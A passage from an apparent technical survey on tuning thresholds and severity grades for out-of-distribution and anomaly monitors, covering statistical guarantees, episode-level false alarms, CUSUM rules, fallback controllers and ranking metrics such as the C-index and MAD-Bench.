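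Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to duplicate images from the rarer group until errors made up roughly half of the tuning set, and then maximise F1. The other was to maximise the g-mean, the square root of recall times specificity, where specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. A monitor that flags everything has zero specificity, so its g-mean is also zero. Monitors tuned with balanced F1 caught more errors but raised more false alarms than those tuned with the g-mean.

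In answer to the first research question, a monitor cannot do as well without prior knowledge of the threat as with it. Tuning on normal images and the target threat gave the best results. Adding the target to a tuning set that already held the other eight threats made no significant difference, probably because the target's images were diluted among the rest.

Dang and colleagues also tested whether tuning on examples of other threats helps detect an unknown one. It helped when they tuned with balanced F1 but hurt when they tuned with the g-mean, so they compared the better version of each approach. Tuning on normal images alone with the g-mean gave a higher g-mean at test than tuning on normal images plus other threats with balanced F1 (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), and F1 did not differ significantly (p = 0.2). They advise tuning on normal images alone when the threat is unknown.

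A Mahalanobis monitor on CIFAR-10 suggests why the extra threats can hurt. These threats included very strange-looking images that the network still classified correctly, and almost invisible attacks that caused errors. Both groups of scores spread out and overlapped. As a result, balanced F1 gave a threshold that was too low, and the g-mean gave one that was too high.

These results need some care when applied to one-class detection. The "normal only" set still included labeled examples of the classifier's mistakes, which made up 7% to 27% of the normal images. A designer tuning an OOD detector on normal images has no equivalent examples, because none of those images are OOD. The statistical tests also compare ranks across 216 pairs of monitor and threat, so they show which tuning set tends to perform better but not how many more errors it catches.

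Dang and colleagues also tested the common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions. Thresholds tuned for the g-mean had better F1 and g-mean scores, while the 95% rule had better precision and specificity. A percentile threshold holds false alarms to the chosen rate but misses some detections as a result.

### Guaranteed detection from unlabelled data

Controlling missed detections doesn't require labelled OOD inputs. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) consider a survey of freshwater insects. A classifier is trained to recognise certain species, but each new sample also contains some unlabelled insects of other species. Biologists have a reasonable idea of what share of the sample these insects make up.

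The method needs a set of normal examples and an unlabelled set in which a share π is OOD. For any threshold t, let F₀(t) be the share of normal scores at or below t, F_m(t) the same share in the unlabelled set, and F₁(t) the same share among OOD inputs, which is the missed detection rate. The unlabelled set is a mixture, so F_m(t) = (1 − π)F₀(t) + πF₁(t), and therefore

F₁(t) = [F_m(t) − (1 − π)F₀(t)]/π

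Suppose 10% of an unlabelled set is OOD. At a threshold of 2.0, 99% of normal scores and 91.1% of the unlabelled scores are at or below the threshold. The missed detection rate is (0.911 − 0.9 × 0.99)/0.1, or 20%. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Score both sets with a detector trained on normal data.
2. Compute F₀ and F_m at every observed score.
3. Use the formula to estimate F₁ at each of these scores.
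4. Choose the highest threshold at which the estimate is no more than q, the missed detection rate the designer will accept.

The highest such threshold minimizes false alarms. In the experiments, each normal example was scored using only isolation trees that had not trained on it, so that training would not lower its score.

Dividing by π magnifies sampling errors. With π = 10%, an error of one percentage point in F_m changes the estimated missed detection rate by ten points. To guarantee with probability 1 − δ that the true rate is at most q + ε, each of the two sets needs more than

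n = ½ ln[2/(1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × ((2 − π)/π)²

examples. The table uses δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05.

| Share of OOD inputs in the unlabelled set | Examples needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |
| 0.1% | 3.5 billion |

At 10,000 inputs a day with 10 of them OOD, collecting the unlabelled set would take over 900 years. The designer can shorten this by using a source with a higher share of OOD inputs, since the guarantee still holds if that share differs between the unlabelled set and later use. The OOD inputs must come from the same distribution in both, so Liu and colleagues rule out adversarial settings, where an attacker can choose inputs that the unlabelled set did not contain.

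*PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), the extended version of the work, also shows how to divide a fixed number of examples between the two sets. The sets should be about the same size when OOD inputs are rare, but the unlabelled set should get roughly four fifths of the examples when OOD inputs make up 90% of it.

The formula for n is conservative. In tests on synthetic data with 100 to 10,000 examples in each set, the method generally reached its target of 95% detection when both the sample and the OOD share were large, but often fell short when they were small. On eight real datasets, detection came close to 95% where there was the most data.

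The detection guarantee holds no matter how poor the detector is, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. On six of the real datasets, which were tables of measurements, the false alarm rate ranged from 0.06% to 85%, and at the upper end the monitor flags nearly everything.

The designer also needs to know π or an upper bound on it, but cannot determine π exactly from the data alone, because the same mixture could contain a larger share of OOD inputs if those inputs looked more like normal ones. An upper bound preserves the guarantee as long as OOD inputs generally score at least as high as normal ones, but it lowers the threshold. When Liu and colleagues overstated π by 0.2 to 1 percentage point, the detection rate rose by at most 5 points and the false alarm rate rose by up to 25.

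### Updating the threshold with human labels

If people already check every flagged input, their labels can show what scores OOD inputs get. The system of Vishwakarma and colleagues starts by sending every input to an expert and raises the threshold as labels accumulate. Once it starts accepting inputs automatically, it still sends a random 20% of them to the expert, because otherwise the OOD inputs it misses would never be labeled.

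The system uses the labelled OOD inputs to estimate the missed detection rate at every candidate threshold. Each OOD input found in the random checks counts five times because it represents about five OOD inputs that the system accepted. The system then adds a margin for sampling error to each estimate and chooses the highest threshold at which the total is at most 5%. The paper calls the missed detection rate the "FPR" because it treats normal inputs as positive.

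The margin has to be valid for all thresholds at all times simultaneously, because the system keeps changing the threshold as it sees more data. If the inputs are independent and their distributions stay fixed, the missed detection rate stays below the target with a probability the designer chooses. Changes in the share of OOD inputs do not affect that rate.

The main cost comes at the start, before the system can accept anything. Vishwakarma and colleagues measured this period in simulations with a 5% target:

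| Share of OOD inputs | Inputs labelled before the first automatic acceptance | OOD inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |

The last column, the product of the first two, hardly changes. The system needs about 354 OOD examples before the margin shrinks to 5 points. At ten OOD inputs a day, collecting them would take about 35 days, and experts would have to label all 10,000 inputs every day.

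Even this figure is optimistic, because the experiments used a confidence level of only 80% and a margin narrower than the proven one, whose constants came from simulated coin tosses. With the proven margin at the same confidence level, the system would need more than 8,000 OOD examples.

A new kind of OOD input can push the missed detection rate above its target until enough new labels arrive. Using only the most recent labels speeds up the adjustment, but having fewer labels widens the margin, which causes more false alarms. A more cautious option is to start again when the estimated rate is clearly above the target and send every input to the experts until the system has a new safe threshold.

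Yamada and colleagues extended the system to update the score as well as the threshold. Whenever enough new inputs have been labeled OOD, it trains a small network to separate them from normal ones. The detector is then no longer a one-class classifier, but it can keep missed detections at 5% with fewer false alarms. In two CIFAR-10 tests that started from the energy score, the share of normal inputs accepted ended more than 40% higher than with a fixed score.

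The new score specialises in the OOD inputs it has seen. When the OOD images changed from scenery to the object photographs of CIFAR-100, the system at first missed more of them than the fixed-score version did, but it soon recovered. This fits Dang and colleagues' finding that the best threshold depends on the threat. The proof of the 5% limit also covers a more cautious variant than the one tested. That variant estimates missed detections using only labels that arrived after the current score was trained, whereas the tested version reuses the training labels.

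### False alarms per episode

A false alarm rate of 1% may be acceptable for a factory camera that checks one part a minute. At the same rate, a robot monitor that makes 50 decisions a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. The operator cares about the chance of at least one false alarm during an episode, such as one attempt at a task.

If the decisions are independent and each has a false alarm rate a, the chance of at least one false alarm in an episode of T decisions is 1 − (1 − a)ᵀ. For a = 1% and T = 500, the chance is 99.3%. Keeping that chance to 0.5% requires a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 per decision. Successive scores are usually similar, so false alarms come in clusters and the chance of at least one per episode is lower than the formula gives.

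A designer can avoid assuming independence by taking the highest score from each normal episode and calibrating on these maxima. The percentile method then works as before, with episodes in place of single inputs. Targeting a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per episode requires at least 199 normal episodes, all similar in length to those the monitor will run on.

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) used a 0.5% target per episode to test a monitor for a humanoid robot. The monitor, also called RAPT, is a recurrent neural network that learns how the robot's sensor readings behave in normal simulated runs. It scores each reading by how improbable it is, and raises an alarm if any one score or the average of all the scores is too high. The table shows average results over four simulated tasks, with and without a simple check that each reading is within its normal range.

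| Monitor | AUROC | Anomalous episodes caught, monitor alone | Caught with range check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPT | 0.92 | 75% | 72% |
| LSTM-VAE (a recurrent autoencoder) | 0.77 | 32% | 38% |
| PatchAD (a time-series detector) | 0.73 | 18% | 16% |
| Isolation forest | 0.69 | 18% | 34% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.67 | 14% | 34% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.77, the LSTM-VAE missed about two thirds of the anomalous episodes at this strict limit. Many anomalous episodes scored in the same range as the highest-scoring normal ones, and keeping the false alarm rate low requires a threshold above that range. Adding the range check to Deep SVDD more than doubled the number of anomalies caught, which means that much of the combined method's success came from a rule that needs no learning.

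Munn and colleagues then ran 78 trials on a real robot, 63 of them with problems such as collisions, extra loads and motor faults. RAPT with the range check caught 56 of the 63 and raised a false alarm in one of the 15 normal trials. Deep SVDD caught 18 and raised false alarms in nine normal trials.

Fifteen normal runs are too few to confirm a 0.5% rate. One false alarm in 15 runs is consistent with any true rate from 0.2% to 32%. The false alarm occurred in a ten-minute run, which contains 30,000 decisions, while other runs lasted a minute. The thresholds for the real robot came from three one-minute runs. RAPT sets the threshold for each reading at the highest calibration score plus five standard deviations. With so few runs, the low false alarm rate depends mainly on that added margin.

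### Waiting for several high scores

Raising an alarm only after r scores in a row exceed the threshold, called a run-length rule, also reduces false alarms. If in-distribution scores are independent and each has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, then for r = 3 the chance that three given scores all exceed it is one in a million.

Requiring three high scores in a row delays the alarm, and the delay depends on what share of OOD scores exceed the threshold. If 60% exceed it, three in a row take nine steps on average, compared with fewer than two steps for a single high score. If only 20% exceed it, the average wait is 155 steps, and a short problem may be over by then. The rule also prevents fewer false alarms when normal scores are dependent, since one odd moment can produce several high scores in succession.

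A cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up how far the scores are above their normal level:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + s_t − μ − k), with an alarm when g_t > h

Here μ is the mean normal score, k is an allowance for ordinary variation and h is the alarm limit. Suppose μ + k = 1 and h = 4. A score that stays at 1.8 never crosses a threshold of 2.0, but it adds 0.8 to the sum at every step and sets off the alarm at the sixth. A single score of 3.6 adds only 2.6, and the sum returns to zero after a few normal scores. The rule therefore suits small, persistent faults but can miss a brief, extreme one.

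*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues, 2025) uses a CUSUM to filter the alarms of a monitor for the valves of a space launcher. The monitor bases each decision on a tenth of a second of sensor data, in which normal and faulty valves can look alike. It estimates the probability of a fault, and the CUSUM adds up how far this probability exceeds a set level and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. Basora and colleagues choose both the level and the limit by experiment, because raising either reduces false alarms but delays detection and causes more missed faults.

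### How long an alarm takes

A monitor that eventually detects every fault may still be too slow to prevent damage. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured detection delay in a simulated moon landing controlled by a trained neural network. It used 20 episodes for each of nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine and a gradual change in how the craft moves. Each fault began at step 166 of 500. If a detector never raised an alarm, its delay counted as 334 steps, the rest of the episode.

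The table shows averages over the nine faults for five of the eight detectors. The false alarm rate is the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delays are measured at each detector's own threshold, which is set on normal data.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (PEDM) | 0.87 | 38% | 272 |
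| Time-series features | 0.84 | 38% | 49 |
| Autoencoder | 0.71 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 74% | 109 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.50 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM predicts the craft's next state from its current state and the engine command, then scores the prediction error. It had the best AUROC but the longest delay. The delay was long because PEDM's threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile. When a fault exaggerated the craft's movements, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.93 but took 297 steps to raise an alarm. The detector based on time-series features had an AUROC of 0.90 and took 27 steps.

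The thresholds followed different rules, so the detectors' delays were not measured at the same false alarm rate. This matters because a detector that flags everything has no delay. For a fault that affected only the main engine, the cumulative sum had the shortest delay, at 146 steps, but its AUROC of 0.47 was slightly worse than guessing, so its early alarms are weak evidence of a fault.

Mittag and colleagues expected the cumulative sum to do best on sustained changes, such as the gradual one, but it did not. The result shows that a rule needs testing even when it seems well suited to a type of fault. The experiment covers only one simulated task and one trained controller, so it can't establish that cumulative sums are generally weak.

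Scores can also change during an episode even when nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues ran the detectors on normal landings and checked whether scores were higher after step 166 than before it. For a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, this comparison gave an AUROC of 0.81. With a fixed threshold, such a detector would raise most of its false alarms late in the landing. A threshold that varies during the task, like the one Xu and colleagues use for their robot, can correct for this.

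## Turning an anomaly score into a severity grade

A severity grade can describe how far an input lies from the normal data, how improbable its score would be if the input were normal, or how much harm will follow if the system carries on as usual. A designer can calculate the first two from normal data alone, but harm also depends on what the system is doing. For example, a self-driving car may give a plastic bag on the road the same anomaly score as a fallen motorcyclist, although it can safely drive over the bag and would injure or kill the motorcyclist.

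### Five ways to grade the same score

In the running example, the 99th percentile q is 2.0, the safety factor c is 1.2, the threshold τ is 2.4 and the new score s is 3.6. We also assume that the 999 calibration scores have a mean μ of 1.0 and a standard deviation σ of 0.4, and that three of them are above 2.4 but none reaches 3.6. The table shows the results of five formulas for scores of 2.4 (the threshold), 3.6 and 7.2. The last row uses the conformal p-value, which is the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new score, counting the new score as one of them.

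| Grade | Formula | s = 2.4 | s = 3.6 | s = 7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the threshold | s/τ | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Relative excess | (s − τ)/τ | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Halving rule | 0.5^(s/τ) | 50% | 35% | 13% |
| Standardised distance | (s − μ)/σ | 3.5 | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| Negative logarithm of the p-value | −log₁₀ p | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The ratio, the relative excess and the halving rule contain the same information, since each can be calculated from either of the others. But when the score rises from 3.6 to 7.2, the ratio doubles while the relative excess quadruples, so the meaning of "twice as severe" depends on which measure is used.

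The halving rule produces a percentage that falls as the score rises. This percentage is not the probability that the input is normal, though the two are easy to confuse. That probability depends on how common OOD inputs are and how they score, and the formula doesn't include either factor. A score of 1.0, the average for normal inputs, gets only 75%, and a score at the threshold gets 50% wherever the designer puts the threshold.

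The standardised distance counts standard deviations above the mean normal score. Unlike the ratio, it stays the same if the designer adds a constant to every score. If normal scores were Gaussian, only one in 25 billion would be at least 6.5 standard deviations above the mean, but real scores often have heavier tails.

The p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring them or moving the zero point doesn't change it. But it also ignores how far apart the scores are.

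### Why the p-value stops at 0.001

The p-value counts the new input itself, so it cannot fall below 1/1,000 here. Scores of 3.6, 7.2 and 7,200 therefore all get a logarithmic grade of 3, even though an operator would most like to rank extreme inputs like these.

The scale is coarse below that limit too. Only three calibration scores are above the threshold, so a flagged input can only have a p-value of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 or 0.004, which correspond to grades of 3.0, 2.7, 2.5 and 2.4. A grade of 4 would require at least 9,999 calibration examples, and a grade of 6 about a million.

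A designer can estimate p-values below the limit by fitting a curve to the tail, but the three peaks-over-threshold curves from the earlier example give very different answers. With an exponential tail, about one normal input in 17,000 scores above 3.6. With a power-law tail (ξ = 0.2), it is one in 2,400. With ξ = −0.2, no normal input can score above 3.3. It is therefore safer to report "p = 0.001, the lowest possible" alongside a grade based on distance.

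### Keeping the safety factor out of the grade

Since τ = c × q, any grade computed by dividing the score by the threshold also depends on the safety factor. The table shows how changing only c affects the grade for the score of 3.6.

| Safety factor | Threshold | Ratio | Relative excess | Halving rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 35% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 44% |

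A team that raises the factor to get fewer false alarms makes every departure look milder, and its new grades no longer match those in its old logs. Changing the threshold also changes how the relative excesses of two inputs compare. A score of 3.6 has four times the excess of a score of 2.7 when the threshold is 2.4, but only 2.3 times the excess when the threshold is 2.0.

The remedy is to use τ only to decide whether to flag an input, and to grade the input against the percentile q. The grade is then s/q = 1.8, whatever the safety factor. The standardised distance and the p-value don't involve the factor either. All three still change when the designer recalibrates, so the log should include the raw score, q, c and the version of the calibration set. Anyone can then recalculate old grades on the new scale.

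### Making different detectors comparable

A system with several detectors needs severity grades that mean roughly the same thing for each one, but raw scores can differ widely. *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores* (Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues, 2011) shows this with several detectors run on one toy dataset. Nearest-neighbour distances stayed below about 1.2, while scores from a method that compares angles between points went above 80,000, and the lowest of those scores marked the outliers.

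Their solution has two steps. The first makes typical normal inputs score about zero and outliers score high, by subtracting a baseline or turning the scale around. The second squeezes the scores into the range from 0 to 1. One version uses the standardised distance z:

grade = max(0, erf(z/√2))

For positive z, erf(z/√2) is the share of a Gaussian distribution within z standard deviations of the mean. Any score at or below the mean gets a grade of 0.

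Kriegel and colleagues compared scalings by treating each grade as a probability and measuring its average error, giving outliers as a group the same weight as normal points. Assigning every point the same grade produces an error of 50%. For nearest-neighbour distances on a dataset of handwritten digits, the error was 31% when they stretched the scores to fit between 0 and 1, 27% with ranks, 12% with the Gaussian formula and 13% with a gamma distribution. Scaling cannot fix a detector that ranks inputs badly. One such detector had an error of 54% on the same digits with stretching and 58% with the Gaussian formula.

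This formula separates outliers from normal points well but is little use for grading inputs that a monitor has already flagged. In the running example, it converts a score of 2.4 to 0.9995 and a score of 3.6 to 0.9999999999, so every flagged input gets a value of practically 1. Kriegel and colleagues also warn that putting different detectors' scores on the same range does not make them mean the same thing, because each detector is still based on its own assumptions about what an outlier is.

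Röchner, Marques and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores* that outliers lower their own grades when the mean and standard deviation are calculated from data that includes them. The same can happen to a monitor with a contaminated calibration set. Suppose nine of the 999 calibration examples are really OOD and score 10. The mean rises only from 1.0 to 1.08, but the standard deviation rises from 0.4 to 0.94, so the standardised distance of a new input that scores 3.6 drops from 6.5 to 2.7.

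Röchner and colleagues replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.48 times the median distance from the median, which equals the standard deviation for Gaussian data. Nine extreme scores out of 999 barely change either value. They tested this and similar replacements on 231 sets of scores, from 11 detectors and 21 datasets, and found that the replacements can improve the grades of outliers. In the case they show in detail, the outliers' grades moved towards 1, as they should, while the errors on normal points grew slightly.

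### A trust score for a phone

In *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing*, Lantzos, Syrigos and colleagues (2026) use the halving rule in a monitor that checks whether a phone is still in its owner's hands. Three language models process the phone's system logs, one for network addresses, one for the timing of battery changes and one for the surrounding Wi-Fi networks. Each outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that the logs look as usual.

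The monitor takes the negative logarithm of each of the three confidences and standardises the results. The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale, so a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.7 and one of 0.01 becomes 4.6. The anomaly score D is the average distance to the five nearest training examples, and the threshold is the 99.9th percentile of the training distances, 1.725. An access-control system receives the grade 0.5^(D/1.725) and can restrict access gradually as the grade falls, instead of just locking the phone.

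The monitor raised 12 false alarms on 2,041 log entries from normal use. This rate of 0.59% is about six times the intended 0.1%, which is unsurprising because the threshold was a percentile of training scores. The monitor also caught all 182 anomalies that Lantzos and colleagues inserted into the logs, such as unknown addresses and an app that drained the battery. These results come from a single phone and concern only the yes-or-no threshold. The researchers did not specify how much access a grade such as 35% should allow, or test whether gradual restrictions work better than a lock.

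### Adding up excesses at Ford

A car transmission goes through several test phases at the end of the production line, and it may behave oddly in more than one. Bisheh, Moradi and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems*, combine the phases into one grade so that engineers at Ford know which units to inspect first:

A = Σ w × (a − t)/t, over the phases in which a > t

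Here, a is the unit's anomaly score in a phase, t is the threshold for that phase, and w is the phase's weight. The weights add up to 1 and are equal unless experts have reason to prefer others. Dividing by t stops phases with large thresholds from dominating the sum.

With five equally weighted phases, a unit that scores three times the threshold in one phase gets a grade of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A unit that scores 1.5 times the threshold in three phases gets 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 and ranks lower. A unit just below the threshold in all five phases gets zero.

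The score a is Hotelling's T², the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average transmission. Bisheh and colleagues note that any one-class classifier with a percentile threshold would also work. Because the distance is squared, a unit at 1.5 times the limiting distance has a relative excess of 1.25 instead of 0.5.

T² is also limited as a grade because it has a ceiling for any unit used to calculate the mean and covariance. If m units are used, the T² of each cannot exceed (m − 1)²/m, because an extreme unit inflates the covariance used to score it. In one batch of 1,545 transmissions, this ceiling is 1,543. Six of the eleven readings above the threshold were between 1,537 and 1,543, so T² was little use for ranking them by severity. In another batch, a transmission that Ford had already rejected reached 12.1 million, which is possible only for a unit left out of the calculation. To make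 grades comparable, the mean and covariance should come from normal units that are not being graded.

Bisheh and colleagues checked the ranking by plotting the signals of the top 5% of units, which looked unusual. In a separate test, warranty records or company experts supported 10 of 16 flags.

They also propose learning the weights from warranty claims. The program would feed a weighted sum of the excesses into a sigmoid function, which turns it into a probability of a fault, and adjust the weights whenever a claim arrives or a year passes without one. As written, this has three flaws:

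- The sum uses a − t without dividing by t, so phases with large thresholds can dominate again.
- A unit below every threshold has a sum of zero, which the sigmoid function turns into a fault probability of 50%.
- If such a unit later fails, the weights do not change, so the system cannot learn from the faults it missed.

Bisheh and colleagues report no results for this step, because the transmissions are too new to have produced enough claims.

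### Green, amber and red

Many operators need a few levels, each with its own instruction, more than they need a number. Givnan, Chalmers and colleagues (2021), in *Real-Time Predictive Maintenance using Autoencoder Reconstruction and Anomaly Detection*, set such levels for a motor at a steel manufacturer. An autoencoder reconstructs five-second windows of the motor's field current, and two limits on the reconstruction error define three bands:

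| Band | Reconstruction error | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the 99.95th percentile of training errors | None |
| Amber | Between that percentile and the highest training error | Plan maintenance |
| Red | Above the highest training error | Intervene immediately |

The error rose into the red band 70 minutes before the motor failed and stayed there. This is one failure of one motor, and Givnan and colleagues do not report how often new data from a healthy motor would reach amber or red. Even at the training rate of 0.05%, a motor running all day would produce about nine amber windows, so it makes sense to treat a single amber window differently from a long run of them.

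Lengthening the window from five to ten seconds moved the two limits closer together, which narrowed the amber band. Givnan and colleagues found the ten-second version more sensitive to small deviations but considered the five-second version better at showing severity.

A limit set at the highest normal score rises as data accumulate, so the same input can change bands. Under the exponential fit in the running example, the highest of 999 scores averages about 2.9, so a score of 3.6 is well into the red band. With ten times as many calibration examples, the highest score would average about 3.6, and the same input would be on the border between amber and red. A limit set at a second percentile, such as the 99.9th, stays roughly the same as data accumulate.

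The safety factor can also define a severity band instead of only raising the threshold. Scores between q = 2.0 and cq = 2.4 could be amber, which the system only logs, and scores above 2.4 could be red. Operators would then see how many inputs score above q but aren't graded red because of the factor.

### What the system does with the grade

Severity grades are useful only if they lead to different actions. The mildest response is to log the input for later study. A system can also ask a person, slow down, or hand over to a fallback controller that doesn't use the suspect component. The time available limits the choice. An engineer can inspect a motor that will fail in 70 minutes, but there is no time to ask a person what to do when a pedestrian is running towards a car.

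The natural use for a continuous grade is to slow the robot down. It could multiply its speed limit by τ/s whenever the score s is above the threshold τ, which would reduce the limit to two thirds of normal at a score of 3.6 and one third at 7.2. The monitors in recent studies of learned control instead switch controllers at a single threshold, so scores of 3.6 and 7.2 have the same effect.

In *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025) simulate a drone flying through caves. Its learned controller is fast but unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings, and its conventional controller is slower but safer. A monitor scores how improbable the surroundings are, given the caves seen in training, and switches to the conventional controller when the score is too high. The table shows the share of 100 flights that succeeded and the average time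 they took.

| Environment | Learned controller | Conventional controller | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block (used in training) | 100%, 36 s | 100%, 40 s | 99%, 39 s |
| Pillars (new) | 71%, 28 s | 94%, 60 s | 92%, 51 s |
| Tunnels (used in training) | 88%, 43 s | 93%, 145 s | 92%, 46 s |
| Chamber (new) | 76%, 38 s | 86%, 133 s | 84%, 51 s |

Switching came within two percentage points of the conventional controller everywhere and took less than half the time in the two large caves. It clearly beat the learned controller among the pillars, but its eight-point lead in the chamber could be chance with 100 flights.

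*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) applies the same idea to a car approaching a pedestrian. Ten small networks predict where the pedestrian will go, and the score measures how much they disagree. When the score exceeds the threshold, the car ignores the predictions and keeps clear of every place the pedestrian could reach at top speed. When the score falls again, the car returns to normal driving.

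The monitor detected 91.3% of abnormal behaviour with a false alarm rate of 4.4%. In 20 simulations, some with a pedestrian who deliberately ran at the car, the switching car never hit anyone. A car that always relied on the predictions hit the running pedestrian, while one that was always cautious avoided collisions but consistently failed to reach its destination. With an ordinary pedestrian, the switching car got past in 60% of runs and the car that always relied on the predictions in 70%, a difference of one or two runs. Contreras and colleagues concede that their fallback may be too cautious in crowds, where an intermediate level of caution might help.

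A fallback can itself be dangerous, as when a drone loses its vision over a busy road and lands there. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023), the drone calculates two plans at every step, one for its task and one for reaching safety without vision. Both plans begin with the same move, so the safety plan still works if the alarm comes one step later. In a simulation, the drone slowed down before a road and crossed only once it had a plan for landing safely on the far side. A drone that looked for a safety plan only after its vision failed came down in the road. The drone simulations assumed a perfect monitor, so they tested the planning but not the detection.

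Sinha and colleagues set the alarm for a real monitor using recorded failures of the vision system instead of normal data, which lets them limit missed failures. Because the p-value's lower limit also applies here, they need more than 19 recorded failures to keep missed failures to 5%. With fewer, the monitor would sound the alarm at every step.

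## Whether severity grades match actual harm

A severity grade helps operators set priorities only if inputs with higher grades tend to lead to more harm. Harm can mean a wrong answer from the monitored model or damage in the world, such as a broken part or an overlooked cancer. A designer has to test whether harm rises with the anomaly score.

Suppose a camera inspects metal brackets. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the anomaly score is an autoencoder's squared reconstruction error, summed over all pixels. A new lamp makes all 65,536 pixels 0.05 brighter than the reconstruction, which adds 65,536 × 0.05², or about 164, to the score. A hairline crack changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each, which adds 25. An image of a sound bracket under the new lamp therefore gets a much higher severity grade than an image of the cracked bracket, although the cracked one may fail.

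*A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) uses "severity" to mean how hard a new class is to detect, rather than how much harm it causes. The most severe classes look most normal to the classifier, so they get the lowest anomaly scores. One hard case is the Viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the Monarch. All 525 classifiers in the study labelled more than half of the Viceroys as Monarchs.

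### Measuring whether scores follow severity

Suppose experts sort test inputs into levels, from L₀ (normal) to Lₙ (most severe). The concordance index, or C-index, is the share of pairs from different levels in which the more severe input has the higher score:

C = Σ 1[s(x) > s(y)] / Σ |Lₐ| × |L_b|

The bottom sum runs over all pairs of levels with a > b, and the top sum over all inputs x in Lₐ and y in L_b. The term 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. As with AUROC, random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

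For example, a normal part scores 1.0, a scratched part (level 1) scores 3.6 and a cracked part (level 2) scores 2.8. The crack scores lower than the scratch, so only two of the three pairs are in the right order and the C-index is 0.67. The AUROC is still 1, because it only compares damaged parts with normal ones, and both damaged parts score higher than the normal one.

Kendall's tau-b also compares pairs, but it runs from −1 to 1 and takes ties into account:

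τ_b = (P − Q)/√[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs in the right order and Q the number in the wrong order. X counts pairs that tie only on the score, and Y counts pairs that tie only on severity. For the three parts, tau-b is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Adding a second normal part that scores 1.5 gives P = 4, Q = 1 and Y = 1, so tau-b is 3/√30, or 0.55. If the crack scored highest, tau-b would still be 0.91, because tau-b reaches 1 only when all inputs at the same severity level have the same score.

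Neither measure takes into account how far apart two levels are. Yi, Jung and Park (2024), in *Performance Metric for Multiple Anomaly Score Distributions with Discrete Severity Levels*, propose a weighted sum of AUROCs:

A = Σ p_ij × a_ij, over all pairs of levels i < j

Here a_ij is the AUROC for telling level j from the milder level i, and the weights p_ij add up to 1. The weights can be equal, proportional to the difference in level number, or proportional to a physical difference such as the length of a defect.

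The measure was tested on vibration recordings of bearings with defects 0.3, 1.0 and 3.0 mm long. One detector, which used the machine's rotation frequency, separated faulty bearings from normal ones perfectly but gave larger defects lower scores. The table compares this detector's results with those of a detector that finds every fault but ranks the three defect sizes in reverse order.

| Weights | Perfect detection, reversed order | Actual detector |
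|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| By level number | 0.600 | 0.601 |
| By defect length | 0.443 | 0.445 |

A maintenance team that inspected the highest-scoring bearings first would have started with the smallest defects. Combining this score with two others raised the result to at least 0.99 with all three kinds of weights, but Yi and colleagues chose this combination based on its results on the same test recordings.

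All these measures depend only on ranking. Even with a C-index of 1, an input with twice the score may not be twice as harmful, and a given score may not correspond to a particular risk. Medical researchers use the C-index to evaluate models that predict survival times, and *The C-index illusion* (2026) examines how published models can rank cases well while their predicted risks are wrong.

### MAD-Bench

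*Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAD-Bench, the largest test of severity ranking described here. It has six datasets with 31 subsets, and each detector trains only on normal images.

Two of the medical datasets, on COVID-19 and diabetic eye disease, already had a severity label for each image. For the other four datasets, the researchers assigned a level to each class, so all images of one defect type have the same level. They based the levels for factory products on the cost of the defect, and left out classes whose level was unclear. In the dog dataset, one breed is normal, and the levels are other breeds, cats, birds and flowers. These levels measure resemblance to the normal breed rather than harm.

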